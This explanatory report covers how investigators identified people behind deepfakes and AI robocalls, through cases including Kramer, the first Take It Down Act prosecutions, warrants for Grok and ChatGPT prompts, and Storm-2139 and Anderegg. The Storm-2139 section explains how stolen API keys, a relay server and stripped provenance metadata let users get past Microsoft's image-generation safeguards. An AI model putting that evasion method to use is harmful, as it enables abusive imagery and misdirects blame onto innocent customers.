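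On 13 June the jury found Kramer not guilty on every count. Juries do not give reasons for their verdicts, but Ramer wrote in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that jurors had apparently accepted the defence's arguments. None of those arguments cast doubt on the tracing. Investigators had proved every link from the fake to Kramer, including that he knew the voice was not Biden's, but the jury still had to decide whether his actions were the crime the state had charged.

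### The civil suit and the unpaid bills

The League of Women Voters, a group that promotes voting, and three voters who received the call sued in federal court in 2024. They brought claims under two New Hampshire election laws, the federal law on automated calls and the Voting Rights Act. Lingo, Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting settled. Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting acknowledged that the message "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to the League.

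Kramer ignored the suit, and the court entered a default against him. A defendant in default is treated as having conceded the facts in the complaint, so they did not have to be proven at trial. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge found him liable on all four claims. The judge explained that his acquittal did not bar them because they came under different laws and needed only to be more likely true than not, while a crime must be proven beyond reasonable doubt.

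The three voters all recognised the call as fake, and all three voted. Their claims were still valid because the Voting Rights Act also covers attempts to intimidate voters. The magistrate judge calculated damages of $2,500 each under the phone and state election laws, then tripled them because Kramer had acted knowingly. On 21 November 2025 the district judge approved the award, which totalled $22,500, and an order forbidding Kramer to run such a scheme again.

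Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he said (Insurance Journal, 2025). But the court had entered the default in August 2024, almost ten months before the acquittal, so the acquittal does not explain why he had not responded by then.

He has also refused to pay the $6 million fine. The FCC can refer unpaid fines to the Justice Department for collection, but it did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the case. In the AP's December 2025 report, the latest on whether he has paid, the voters' lawyers said they would consider further action if he did not pay.

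## The first Take It Down Act prosecutions

Prosecutors in Maryland and New Hampshire had to use laws that were not written for deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, created a federal offence for sexual deepfakes. Exactly a year later, federal agents arrested Arturo Hernandez, 20, in Texas and Cornelius Shannon, 51, in New Jersey under the Act. James Strahler of Ohio had already pleaded guilty under the same law, and a judge has since sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

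Judging by the public accounts, investigators in all three cases identified the suspect without first working out which AI tool he had used.

### What the Act makes a crime

The Act makes it a crime to use an online service to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person. A digital forgery is an intimate image, made or altered with AI or other software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a genuine one. A person is identifiable if the image shows their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark.

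If she is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that she did not consent to publication, that she had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. They must also prove that the publisher meant to harm her or that the publication harmed her.

The maximum sentence for publishing a forgery is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish one carries up to 18 months, or 30 if the victim is a minor, according to *Take It Down Act*, a guide by the law firm Versus Texas.

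Of the five links, prosecutors need to show only that the image is fake, that the defendant's account published it, and that he was the person using the account and acted knowingly. A defendant would gain little by arguing that the image was real, because the Act separately forbids publishing genuine intimate images without consent.

Courts could find it harder to decide whether a fake is realistic enough. The first woman to report Strahler could tell some of his images were fake because they looked glossy and mismatched and the body was not like hers. Strahler pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether a reasonable stranger would have noticed.

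The federal offence also covers only people who publish or threaten to publish a fake, not those who make one and keep it. Shay (2026), in *Baytown debate coach accused of creating sexually explicit AI deepfake video*, reports a Texas state case against a college debate coach. According to court records, his girlfriend was going through his phone when she found a sexual deepfake of a woman they both knew. Prosecutors charged him under a Texas law against producing such material. Police learned of the video only because his girlfriend found it, and in a case like this there may have been no publication record to follow.

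### What Hernandez and Shannon are accused of

The government brought separate complaints against Hernandez and Shannon in the Eastern District of New York (26-MJ-96 and 26-MJ-97). A complaint is a sworn outline of enough evidence to justify an arrest, so agents may know much more than it contains. The two men do not appear to be connected (Offenhartz, 2026, *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online*, Associated Press).

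Shannon and Hernandez both allegedly posted albums of deepfakes to adult websites. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, Shannon published at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women, and Hernandez about 113 albums depicting about 50. Offenhartz, citing the complaint, reports at least 240 albums for Shannon. The department's counts start on 19 May 2025, presumably because the Act does not cover forgeries published before it became law.

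The department has not explained what first drew agents to the two accounts, but much of the evidence was public. Peter Beck, who went through the court papers for the newsletter Court Watch, reports that the website listed at least 2.1 million visits to Shannon's page. One of the videos had a politician's nickname in its title. Hernandez allegedly wrote on his account, "All fakes are mine," and added that he posted more every three or four days and took no free requests, according to 6abc's *Texas man accused of taking photos of women he knows* (2026). If he wrote that, it would be strong evidence that he knew the images were fake. It might also help the defence a little, since a visitor who read it would not take the images for genuine. The Act's test is how the image looks as a whole, and it is unclear whether a note elsewhere on the account counts.

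The complaint against Hernandez covers 57 images and videos and nine victims, according to the legal information site FindLaw, which is much less than the albums contain. Prosecutors must prove that each forgery shows an identifiable woman who did not consent, so they probably chose the ones for which they could already do so. FindLaw treats each item as carrying its own two-year maximum, but the Justice Department says each man faces up to two years on the current charge. Prosecutors could raise that maximum by charging separate counts later.

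The charges are allegations, and both men are presumed innocent. When Beck reviewed the cases in July 2026, a judge had released Shannon on a $50,000 bond to await trial, and Strahler's was still the only conviction under the Act.

### From the accounts to two names

Hernandez allegedly used anonymous email addresses and account names. FindLaw describes three things that undid this:

1. The names of his various accounts resembled each other.
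2. An Instagram account on which he gave his real name included an email address associated with the uploads.
3. The IP address used for posting matched the town where he had gone to high school.

The email address is by far the strongest of these clues, because it connects a named account directly to an anonymous one, as Dazhon Darien's recovery phone number did in the Pikesville case. Similar nicknames are only a lead, since strangers often choose similar names. An IP address traced to a town is weaker still, because it fits everyone who lives there.

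But the weaker clues help rule out the main innocent explanation for the email address, that somebody set up an Instagram account in Hernandez's name to frame him, because that person would also have had to post from the right town. The case would be stronger still if the internet provider's records led to his household, or if agents found the images on his devices.

In Shannon's case, Beck reports that the FBI connected the profile picture on the adult site with his motor vehicle records, which include his driving licence photograph. How much this proves depends on whether agents identified Shannon before or after comparing photographs. If they already had his name from the website's records, a match would be good confirmation. If they started with the profile picture and searched millions of licence photographs for a similar face, they could easily have found a lookalike by chance. Beck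 does not say which they did.

Caution is also needed with a profile picture because people can use someone else's. A person who posts strangers' faces on pornographic images might well put a stranger's face on his own account. To rule that out, prosecutors would want login records, payment details or Shannon's computer.

Neither man's alleged mistakes had anything to do with AI. Investigators could have made the same connections if he had been posting stolen films.

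### James Strahler was already known to his victims

Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and had used more than 100 web-based models, according to the ABA Journal's *Man who generated sexually explicit deepfakes may be first convicted*. To find him through the companies that made these tools, police would have had to work out which tool produced each image, and the company behind it would have had to have kept logs.

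A woman in Hilliard, Ohio, told local police that she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days from numbers she did not recognise, according to Cole (2026), *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, which cites the Columbus Dispatch. The messages included threats of sexual assault, real pictures of her and AI-generated images of her having sex with male relatives. Meanwhile, Strahler, a former boyfriend, was pretending to be a concerned friend. He texted her that his heart hurt to see this happening and offered to leave his phone on so that she could always reach him.

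Police questioned him two days after she went to them, and he admitted sending the messages. Neither Beck nor Cole explains why police went to him so quickly, though they would naturally question a recent former partner. His confession largely took the place of the subpoenas used in Pikesville and New Hampshire.

Local prosecutors charged Strahler with misdemeanours in January 2025, and a court ordered him to stay away from his former girlfriend. In April, one of her co-workers began receiving the images, at least one of which he had already admitted sending. She also started getting calls that appeared to come from her bosses' numbers. Spoofing those numbers could not have helped him much, since police already had his name and one of the pictures. When police examined his phone, they found that he had targeted two other former girlfriends and their mothers, and had threatened to send out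 fakes unless the women gave him real nude pictures.

Two more victims called police in June 2025, and local officers then turned to federal law enforcement, according to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law*. Agents arrested him on federal charges that month. Local police had known who he was for about five months when the FBI became involved.

In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. Investigators had found more than 700 images that he had created and posted, some showing boys from his community in sex acts with their mothers and grandmothers. His phone held another 2,400 images and videos that investigators flagged for nudity, violence or abuse of children.

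On 8 September 2026 the judge sentenced him to 15 years. The single forgery count could have added only two or three years, so most of the sentence must be for the stalking and the child abuse images. His case therefore does not show how severely courts will punish people convicted only of publishing deepfakes.

### Who had the original photograph?

A deepfake usually starts with a genuine photograph, which can help identify whoever made the deepfake. This is a third method, alongside company records and the traces that software leaves in a file. Investigators, or more often the victim, find the original picture and then consider who could have had a copy.

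The method narrows the list of possible makers much further when there are several victims. Suppose three women from one school find sexual fakes of themselves online, each made from a picture she had posted only to approved followers. (The numbers are invented.) The first woman has 300 followers and the second has 250, but only 40 people follow both, and nine of those also follow the third. If one of the pictures was online for only one weekend and four of the nine looked at it, the list shrinks to four.

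How far this narrows the search depends on where the original came from:

| Source of the genuine material | Who could have had it | Where it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures secretly taken inside the victim's home | Someone who had been inside, or had put a camera there | Strahler's messages to the woman in Hilliard |
| A private conversation in an office | The people in the room, and anyone they gave the recording to | The voice sample in the Pikesville case |
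| A high school yearbook | Pupils, their families and school staff | One of Hernandez's alleged albums |
| Published pictures of famous women | Anyone | Most of Shannon's alleged albums |

Strahler mixed AI-generated images of the woman with genuine photographs of her undressing and using the bathroom. She had never seen the genuine photographs. Whether or not police reasoned this way, those photographs pointed to someone close to her far more clearly than any analysis of the fakes could.

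The alleged albums in the Hernandez case would have made the method unusually easy to apply. The Justice Department describes albums in which ordinary pictures of a woman changed into fakes of her undressed or having sex, so the original photograph appeared beside the fake. Beck reports that one album began with graduation pictures from a yearbook, and that the accounts advertised the women as people the account holder knew. The court papers described by 6abc also mention classmates, and a friend shown alongside relatives. Anyone who recognised several of the women could have guessed the school, and agents separately matched the IP address to the town where Hernandez had gone to school.

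Young women in Levittown, New York, found altered sexual pictures of themselves on a pornographic website, made from photographs they had posted on social media when they were at school. The victims themselves identified the man responsible, a former schoolmate. He pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to six months in jail. Victims have an advantage over detectives in a case like this because they remember when they took a photograph and whom they shared it with. They also know who else was at the school and who might bear a grudge.

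The method can miss the maker because people pass pictures on. A follower can send a screenshot to someone who follows none of the women, and that person will not be among the nine. A stranger can also get onto the list under a false name. The strongest match may just be someone who follows everybody, and a group of frightened teenagers could easily accuse the wrong classmate. A shortlist is therefore a good reason to subpoena an account's login records, but not to name anyone in public. The method doesn't help if the photograph was already public, like the nurse's portrait in the invented case.

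### The offenders who never reach court

Prosecutors can charge only the people whom investigators have identified, so careless offenders will be overrepresented in these cases. The cases therefore don't show whether people who post sexual deepfakes are generally careless and easy to find.

Court files can greatly overstate the share of offenders who are careless. Suppose that 1,000 people are publishing deepfakes, 200 of them careless and 800 careful, and that investigators identify and charge 10% of the careless ones and 0.5% of the careful ones. The court files would then cover 20 careless people and 4 careful ones, so five in six of the offenders in them would be careless, compared with one in five of all offenders.

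Prosecutors' priorities skew the sample too. Beck observes that they have so far used the Act against people who published on a huge scale and against one man who carried on after police had intervened several times. Publishing more makes people easier to identify. A man with a 1% chance of revealing his identity each time he posted an album would have about a two in three chance of doing so at least once in 113 albums.

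Few people have been charged relative to the amount of material. In June 2026 the US government seized the web addresses of two sites that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. French police arrested one man, who allegedly helped run the sites. Cole (2026) reported in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* that the Manhattan district attorney announced the seizure of 12 more sites in September, containing the likenesses of 1,200 people. Seizing a web address stops visitors from reaching a site there, but it does not reveal who uploaded the pictures. To identify the uploaders, investigators need the site's servers or the cooperation of whoever runs them.

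Kolina Koltai, a researcher interviewed for Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), said that making a fake used to require installing software, but now anyone can do it on a website for a dollar or less. She described the result as "an overwhelming amount of content". Police who cannot investigate all of it will tend to pursue cases that arrive with a suspect, as Strahler's probably did, and this too will make offenders look easier to identify than they are.

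The cases offer some evidence about people who take limited precautions. Hernandez allegedly used anonymous accounts, Strahler used unfamiliar numbers, and in New Hampshire Steve Kramer believed that a spoofed call was untraceable. Precautions like these can fail because of one email address, one former girlfriend or one phone company's log. The cases offer almost no evidence about people who take stronger precautions, such as combining stolen accounts with anonymity tools and software on their own computers.

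A careful maker of deepfakes is probably hardest to trace when his victims are celebrities. The photographs are public and the victims have never met him, so investigators have only the publication record and whatever he lets slip. Someone who makes fakes of people he knows has less room for error, because his victims may suspect him before police send a subpoena. But he may post only once, to a small group, and Beck doubts the Act can do much about such isolated cases.

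A better estimate of how often tracing works would have to start from reports instead of prosecutions, because court files omit the cases where tracing failed. Police forces could publish how many complaints of sexual deepfakes they received, how many they investigated and how many led to a named suspect. Investigators could also pick accounts at random from a seized site and try to identify the person behind each one.

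## Warrants for prompts sent to Grok and ChatGPT

A publication record can show which account posted a fake, while a generation record can also show what the user asked for and which photograph they started from. US investigators have begun to get generation records from the companies behind Grok and ChatGPT. The FBI used a warrant to obtain a known suspect's Grok prompts. Police in Pennsylvania started from reports that Grok's developer had sent to the authorities. Federal agents who knew some of a man's ChatGPT prompts, but not his name, asked OpenAI who had written them.

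### The prompts in the Simon Tuck case

The FBI accuses Simon Tuck of harassing the husband of a woman he used to exercise with. Its affidavit, which the journalist Jason Koebler described in Court Watch in February 2026, alleges that Tuck secretly filmed the woman working out in his garage, sent police to the couple's home with false emergency calls, and made suicide and mass shooting threats while posing as the husband.

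In January the FBI got a warrant for Tuck's conversations with Grok. Pfefferkorn points out that agents already knew who he was, so they could specify the account. They received prompts that had generated about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who "closely resembled" the wife, according to the affidavit.

As in the invented case of the nurse, the prompts show which account made the fakes and that whoever typed them knew the scenes were false, but they do not show who typed them. They are weaker evidence of whom the fakes depict. The prompt that Court Watch reproduces names nobody, and its description of a blonde woman with long wavy hair undressing on a tennis court could fit many people. Prosecutors would need more evidence, such as details peculiar to the wife that recur across the 200 prompts. A photograph of her that Tuck had uploaded would be stronger, but Court Watch does not mention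 one.

The most useful item unrelated to the videos may be a complaint about the husband, and it may prove more useful than the videos themselves. The FBI says Tuck also used Grok to write this complaint, which someone then filed with the husband's employer. The employer had been receiving anonymous allegations that the husband was a child abuser and a drug addict. If the text in the Grok account matches a complaint the employer received, it links Tuck to an anonymous message even if the publication record doesn't identify who posted the videos.

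No verdict or plea appears to be public, so these remain allegations. Court Watch does not report that Tuck sent the videos to anyone, and the Take It Down Act covers only publishing a forgery or threatening to publish one. The videos can still help show motive in a harassment case.

### When the company makes the first report

In Bucks County, Pennsylvania, the investigation began with the AI company. US law requires online services to report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the national clearinghouse. The path from there to an arrest usually runs like this:

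1. The company's software flags a file or a prompt. It may match an upload against the digital fingerprints of known abuse images, or use a classifier that looks for new ones.
2. The company files a report with the clearinghouse. It can include the user's details and the material itself, and nobody needs a subpoena to get it.
3. The clearinghouse reviews the report and sends it to a police force.
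4. Detectives trace the IP address to an internet subscriber. If they want the rest of the account, they go back to the AI company with legal process. Anthropic's request form for police has a field for the clearinghouse's report number.
5. Police search the home with a warrant and look for a device that is logged in to the reported account.

xAI's automated reports flagged 37 image files that someone had uploaded or shared through Grok between 15 and 25 April 2026. According to WPXI (2026), a Pittsburgh television station, the clearinghouse forwarded seven tips to the county in May. Detectives traced the email and IP addresses to subscriber records for the home of a 66-year-old man, and searched it on 5 June. His phone was logged in to the flagged account and held several computer-generated files depicting minors. Prosecutors charged him with sexual abuse of children and possession of child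 pornography, among other felonies, and a court set bail at $200,000, according to CBS News' *Pennsylvania man used X's Grok chatbot to create more than 30 images*.

It is unclear from public reports whether the pictures show real children, so they may not be deepfakes. But the same method would work for deepfakes of children. Police started with the account that had handled the files, which is often the hardest link to establish. They did not need a victim to come forward or to know which tool had made the pictures.

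This path is mostly unavailable to adult victims, because the reporting duty covers only the exploitation of children. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks County man accused of creating child porn using X's AI chatbot* (2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, of which 23,000 appeared to depict children. If these figures are roughly right, more than 99% of the images fell outside the duty.

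### How useful are the reports?

A report without an IP address or a working email address gives police few leads. Grassley (2026) wrote to xAI in April that the clearinghouse had received millions of reports from companies that lacked critical data. xAI replied that the clearinghouse had raised the problem with it in late 2025. xAI said it had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with more complete information by 10 January.

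A class action against xAI alleges that an incomplete report delayed an investigation. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), a Wyoming woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one childhood photograph of her. She says xAI sent the clearinghouse only one tip about her in February, with none of the abusive images and no IP address. Her lawyers at Lieff Cabraser say investigators repeatedly asked xAI for the address, got no answer, and lost weeks. Police eventually found the stepfather, who killed himself two days after they searched his devices and charged him.

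The allegation is hard to reconcile with xAI's letter, but both could be true. The company told Grassley that it had added IP addresses to its reports, but did not say when. Even in its August update, the clearinghouse credited xAI with including location information in "the majority of reports", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

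According to the same update, xAI's reports now include image prompts where relevant. Police can therefore get from a tip the kind of evidence that the FBI needed a warrant to obtain in the Tuck case.

Few reports lead to an arrest. In a July lawsuit against a user, xAI said it had filed 73,604 reports in 2026 and that these had contributed to at least 244 arrests, or about one for every 300 reports, according to Quartz (2026). The true rate is probably higher, since arrests take time and one user can generate several reports. xAI's total is also doubtful, because in April it told Grassley that it had already filed more than 127,000 reports that year.

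The defendant in that lawsuit, a South Carolina man whom police had already arrested, allegedly opened several accounts under false identities, according to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. The name in a report may therefore be false, which makes the IP address more important.

Automated reports can also be wrong in large numbers. Amazon's AI division filed about 1.1 million reports in 2025 and later concluded, after human review, that 99.6% were false positives. Amazon responded by having people check material detected on the public web, so most of these reports were probably not accusations against customers. The false reports still went into a system that police rely on.

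### Asking OpenAI whose prompts they were

The 2025 warrant to OpenAI used prompts to find an account, the reverse of the Tuck warrant. Agents from Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, had been looking since 2019 for a suspected operator of at least 15 darknet forums, some of which carried child abuse material (heise online's *Precedent*). Darknet sites hide their users' IP addresses, so the agents could not start from an IP address as investigators usually do.

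The man told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and he shared some of his prompts and the replies, which had no apparent connection with the crimes. In one prompt, he reportedly asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The agents included the text in a warrant application for data on the account it came from, including the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations. Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, described the warrant as the first known federal one of its kind.

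OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The government has since arrested a suspect, but it is unclear how much the spreadsheet contributed to the arrest.

The search was narrow because ChatGPT's replies vary. Many people might ask about Sherlock Holmes and Q, but two users would almost never receive the same long answer. Pfefferkorn (2025) concludes in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that the warrant was therefore highly unlikely to identify the wrong person.

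The method could help trace deepfakes. Investigators who find a picture and suspect a particular service could ask the service which account generated that exact picture. ElevenLabs voluntarily did something similar after the New Hampshire robocall, when it traced the recording to a customer. This works only if the service has kept its outputs, or at least the prompts, and can search them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far back the company can search, or how easily.

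### How long the companies keep prompts

Investigators with a warrant can get only what the company still has, and users can delete much of that. When a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it must keep it for legal or security reasons. xAI's consumer terms also give it up to 30 days to delete content when a user asks, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. For business customers, xAI deletes everything by default within 30 days of the end of a session.

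Anthropic agreed with some business customers to retain none of their data, but when it released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in 2026, it began keeping data from those models for 30 days to support its safety work. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) also reports that after xAI's coding tool uploaded far more of its users' data than it needed, Elon Musk promised in July to delete all user data uploaded to the company up to that point. If that included photographs given to Grok's image tool, evidence for cases not yet reported may have been deleted.

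Thirty days is short compared with the time these investigations take. In the Bucks County case, the last flagged file dated from 25 April and the tips reached the county at the end of May. If the user had deleted everything on 25 April, the 30-day deletion could have finished before detectives opened the case. xAI says it keeps the data behind its clearinghouse reports for 12 months, so a reported user cannot erase the evidence this way. An adult victim has no such protection unless police send a preservation request in time.

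### When they disclose, and how often

Apart from child abuse reports, the main way for police to get a user's data without legal process is an emergency request. OpenAI may disclose data if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury, and it asks police to explain why they have no time to get legal process. Anthropic makes a similar exception for imminent physical harm. A fake nude would rarely qualify, however badly it hurts the victim, but a campaign that included death threats might.

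| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for content, July–December 2025 | 75 (data disclosed in 62) | 2 (disclosed in 2) |
| Requests for account details, same period | 224 (disclosed in 146) | 20 (disclosed in 7) |
| Emergency requests, same period | 10 (disclosed in 1) | 0 |
| Reports to the clearinghouse, January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 15,079 |

Requests for AI users' data are growing fast from a low base. OpenAI received 57 requests for account details and 13 for content in the second half of 2024. Both figures were about 11 times higher in the first half of 2026. Anthropic received no requests in the first half of 2025. Messaging services get many more. Snapchat's owner, Snap, received 5,347 US subpoenas and summonses in the second half of 2025.

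OpenAI now sends the clearinghouse about 160 reports for every government request it receives. Some of the reports are duplicates or supplements, but company reporting is still clearly the larger channel.

Most of Anthropic's reports would be little help in finding the maker of a new deepfake, because 12,614 of them came from matching uploads against known abuse images (Anthropic, 2026). A newly made fake is not among those images, so only a classifier can catch it. Anthropic's classifier for new material accounted for 2,018 reports.

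OpenAI, Anthropic and X, the social network linked to Grok, say they normally notify users of government requests unless the law forbids it. Police will usually want a court order delaying the notice, because a suspect who is warned can wipe his phone.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their health, their work and their marriages, and police can use records of those conversations to investigate any crime. Pfefferkorn argues that a company that stores readable data will eventually receive demands for it, and will receive more once police learn that it complies. She asks how OpenAI would respond to a warrant about protest or abortion. Stanford researchers led by Jennifer King found that six leading US developers use what people type to improve their models, that some offer no way to opt out, and that some keep data for long periods (Stanford HAI).

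The companies reply that they check each request and reject those that are too broad or vague. Anthropic adds that governments should ask the customer directly where possible. These safeguards suit a warrant like the one in the Tuck case, which covers one person whom police already have reason to suspect. They are less reassuring about how much data the companies store, which is privacy lawyers' main concern.

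Reverse warrants, which seek the identity of everyone who did a certain thing, are a greater danger. Pfefferkorn's example is a warrant for everyone who searched for the address of a building that burned down. It might identify the arsonist, but also the party guests and the pizza delivery driver. The deepfake equivalent would be a demand for every user who asked for a picture of a certain actress in a swimsuit. The list would expose all of them, though most would have committed no crime. A request based on the exact fake mostly avoids exposing innocent users, since it should lead to one account.

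OpenAI requires requests to unambiguously identify the accounts at issue. This would seem to exclude broad requests, but it is only company policy, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would defend it in court. Such requests can grow quickly in number. After Google began to comply with warrants for everyone who had been near a crime scene, they came to make up more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. A generation service could do the same with prompts and pictures, but police investigating a single fake would then lose those records too.

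## Stolen accounts and models run at home: Storm-2139 and United States v. Anderegg

The Grok and ChatGPT warrants were useful because a company had logged the prompts and the account apparently belonged to the person who typed them. Neither is always the case. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used other people's accounts, so the company's logs pointed to innocent customers. Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, allegedly ran an image model on his own laptop, so no company had a log. Investigators identified suspects in both cases, but they had to use other records.

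### A business built on stolen keys

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service lets business customers build OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E, into their own software. With each request, the software sends an API key, a string of 52 random letters and numbers that identifies the customer. The key works like a password, so anyone with a copy can pass as the customer.

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys to make images the company prohibits. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) says that thieves had taken keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft doesn't know how they got all of them. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves use software to search for them.

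According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group had three layers. Creators wrote the software, providers adapted it and supplied it to customers, often with different tiers of service and payment, and users made the pictures, many of them sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft says the group generated thousands of harmful images. The company has kept the celebrities' names out of its court filings.

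### Why the logs pointed to the wrong people

Microsoft had the kind of generation records investigators want. To catch abuse, it stores prompts and images from the service for up to 30 days, unless it has allowed a customer to switch this off. But it files them under the customer's identifier, so when a thief uses a stolen key, the thief's prompts go into the customer's file. A warrant for that file would produce the contact and billing details of an innocent company.

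The IP address would not have corrected the mistake. Users' requests reached Microsoft through a relay server that the group controlled, so Microsoft did not see the users' home connections. If, for example, 200 people had shared one stolen key through the relay on the same evening, Microsoft's log would show which prompt produced which picture, but it would attribute every prompt to one customer, with no sign that different people had typed them.

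Microsoft's service attached provenance metadata to each picture, identifying the service as its source. Storm-2139's software could remove this metadata and substitute its own. If the original metadata survived, it would lead an investigator to Microsoft, and Microsoft's logs would identify the customer whose key was stolen. A user-level watermark would have had the same weakness, because it also identifies an account. Content analysis and account records can therefore both lead to the same wrong party.

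A business can usually clear itself, for example by showing that it never used the image generator, but private individuals may find this harder. In the invented case of the nurse, police relied on a payment card in the younger son's name. If a thief had taken over the son's account, the card would still have led police to the son, and only the search of his phone would have shown that he hadn't made the images.

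The group's own equipment probably held the best record of who had asked for what. Microsoft says the relay logged prompts and saved the finished images to a rented Amazon computer in Virginia. People who resell access have to manage their users, so they end up keeping their own generation records. Police who seized those records would learn far more about the users than they could from Microsoft's logs, although the records might list users only by nickname.

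### How Microsoft put names to nicknames

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people, listed as Does 1 to 10, in federal court in Virginia. Its claims covered hacking, copyright, trademarks and racketeering, so it did not need a deepfake law. It could sue there partly because the organisations that run web addresses ending in .org and .net are in Virginia. Their location also gave the court practical power over people who lived abroad.

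The judge allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. ChannelE2E reports that this let the company redirect the site's traffic to a server run by its own investigators. Anyone whose software still tried to connect would then have revealed an IP address to Microsoft instead of to the group.

After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, the lawsuit also prompted members to speculate, in channels that Microsoft was watching, about who the Does were. One post said that a leading member called Fiz had leaked his real first name, Arian, on two code-hosting websites, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile. Suspected members also emailed Microsoft's lawyers, trying to blame each other. One email said that a person called Drago was using and selling Azure access, and that all his information was public.

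In February 2025 Microsoft released the real names of four defendants: Fiz, whom it identified as Arian Yadegarnia of Iran; Drago, in the United Kingdom; and two others, in Hong Kong and Vietnam. The complaint links each of them to specific equipment or code. It alleges that Fiz controlled the web page and code repository that distributed the group's software, and that the defendant in Hong Kong kept a version of the relay in a repository under his own nickname.

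Control of a repository is good evidence against the person using a nickname, because publishing there requires the account's password, and the hosting company has login records that can be subpoenaed. Microsoft's published evidence for the real names is weaker. Rivals in a criminal group have good reason to give a false name. The LinkedIn profile in Microsoft's screenshot had no posts and no followers, and anyone could have set it up. Microsoft says it learned the names through "investigation and discovery", so it may have much better unpublished records.

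Microsoft got furthest in identifying the people who ran the operation. Of the seven users in the amended complaint, it accuses four of making sexual images of celebrities but lists them only by nickname, so a celebrity would still not have the name of the person who made a fake of her. The other three, who apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules, are identified only by country. Law360's docket listing, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), still has the seven unnamed users in its title.

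Microsoft also identified suspects in Illinois and Florida. It withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and it dropped its claims against the Illinois suspect but can sue again. The Record reported at the time that the company was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad. No judgment in the lawsuit or criminal charge arising from it appears to be public. The accusations against the four named men remain allegations.

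### An image model on a laptop in Wisconsin

Microsoft had Storm-2139's prompts and pictures to examine. But prosecutors say Anderegg ran Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's open-weight image model, on his personal laptop, so police had no generation service to subpoena.

Anderegg is accused of making sexual images of children. Prosecutors concede that the images do not show any real child, so they are not deepfakes, but the evidence would have been much the same if he had made deepfakes of a real person.

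The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Brief in Support of Detention* (2024) describes how police found Anderegg. In October 2023 Instagram detected that a user had sent AI-generated sexual images of children to a 15-year-old boy, and reported the account to the national clearinghouse. Wisconsin police received two tips in November. The Bucks County case began the same way, except that the report came from the company whose chatbot had handled the pictures, whereas Instagram had only carried the images in Anderegg's case.

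Police then got a warrant for the account's contents, which showed that the user had told the boy which model he used and that it worked from typed prompts. He had told other people that he lived in Wisconsin with his wife and child. Instagram's records led police to an internet account in Anderegg's name at his home in Holmen. Police had searched the same home in 2020, after someone there tried to download known abuse files, but nobody was charged.

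When they searched it again in February 2024, they seized a laptop with the model installed. The laptop held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, including hundreds or possibly thousands of sexual images of children, and evidence of the prompts. Prosecutors say the devices also linked Anderegg to the Instagram account.

The laptop therefore held most of what a generation service would have logged. Running a model at home makes that record harder for police to get. They can get a company's log without entering anyone's house, and can sometimes ask a company who made a particular picture. But to search a laptop, they must already have a suspect and enough evidence to persuade a judge.

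Investigators identified Anderegg as a suspect from one day of messages. Prosecutors wrote that he was "only caught because Instagram detected and reported" what he sent. They warned that if the messages had been end-to-end encrypted, so that only the sender and recipient could read them, the boy would very probably have been the only person able to report him. Prosecutors had a reason to stress how hard he would be to catch, because they wanted a judge to keep him in custody. Still, their account includes no sign that police were looking for him before Instagram's report, even though police had searched his home three years earlier.

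### May he keep such images at home?

In May 2024 a grand jury charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending obscene material to a child under 16. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors* gives 70 years as the maximum sentence for all four counts. The district judge dismissed the possession count but kept the other three, and the government appealed.

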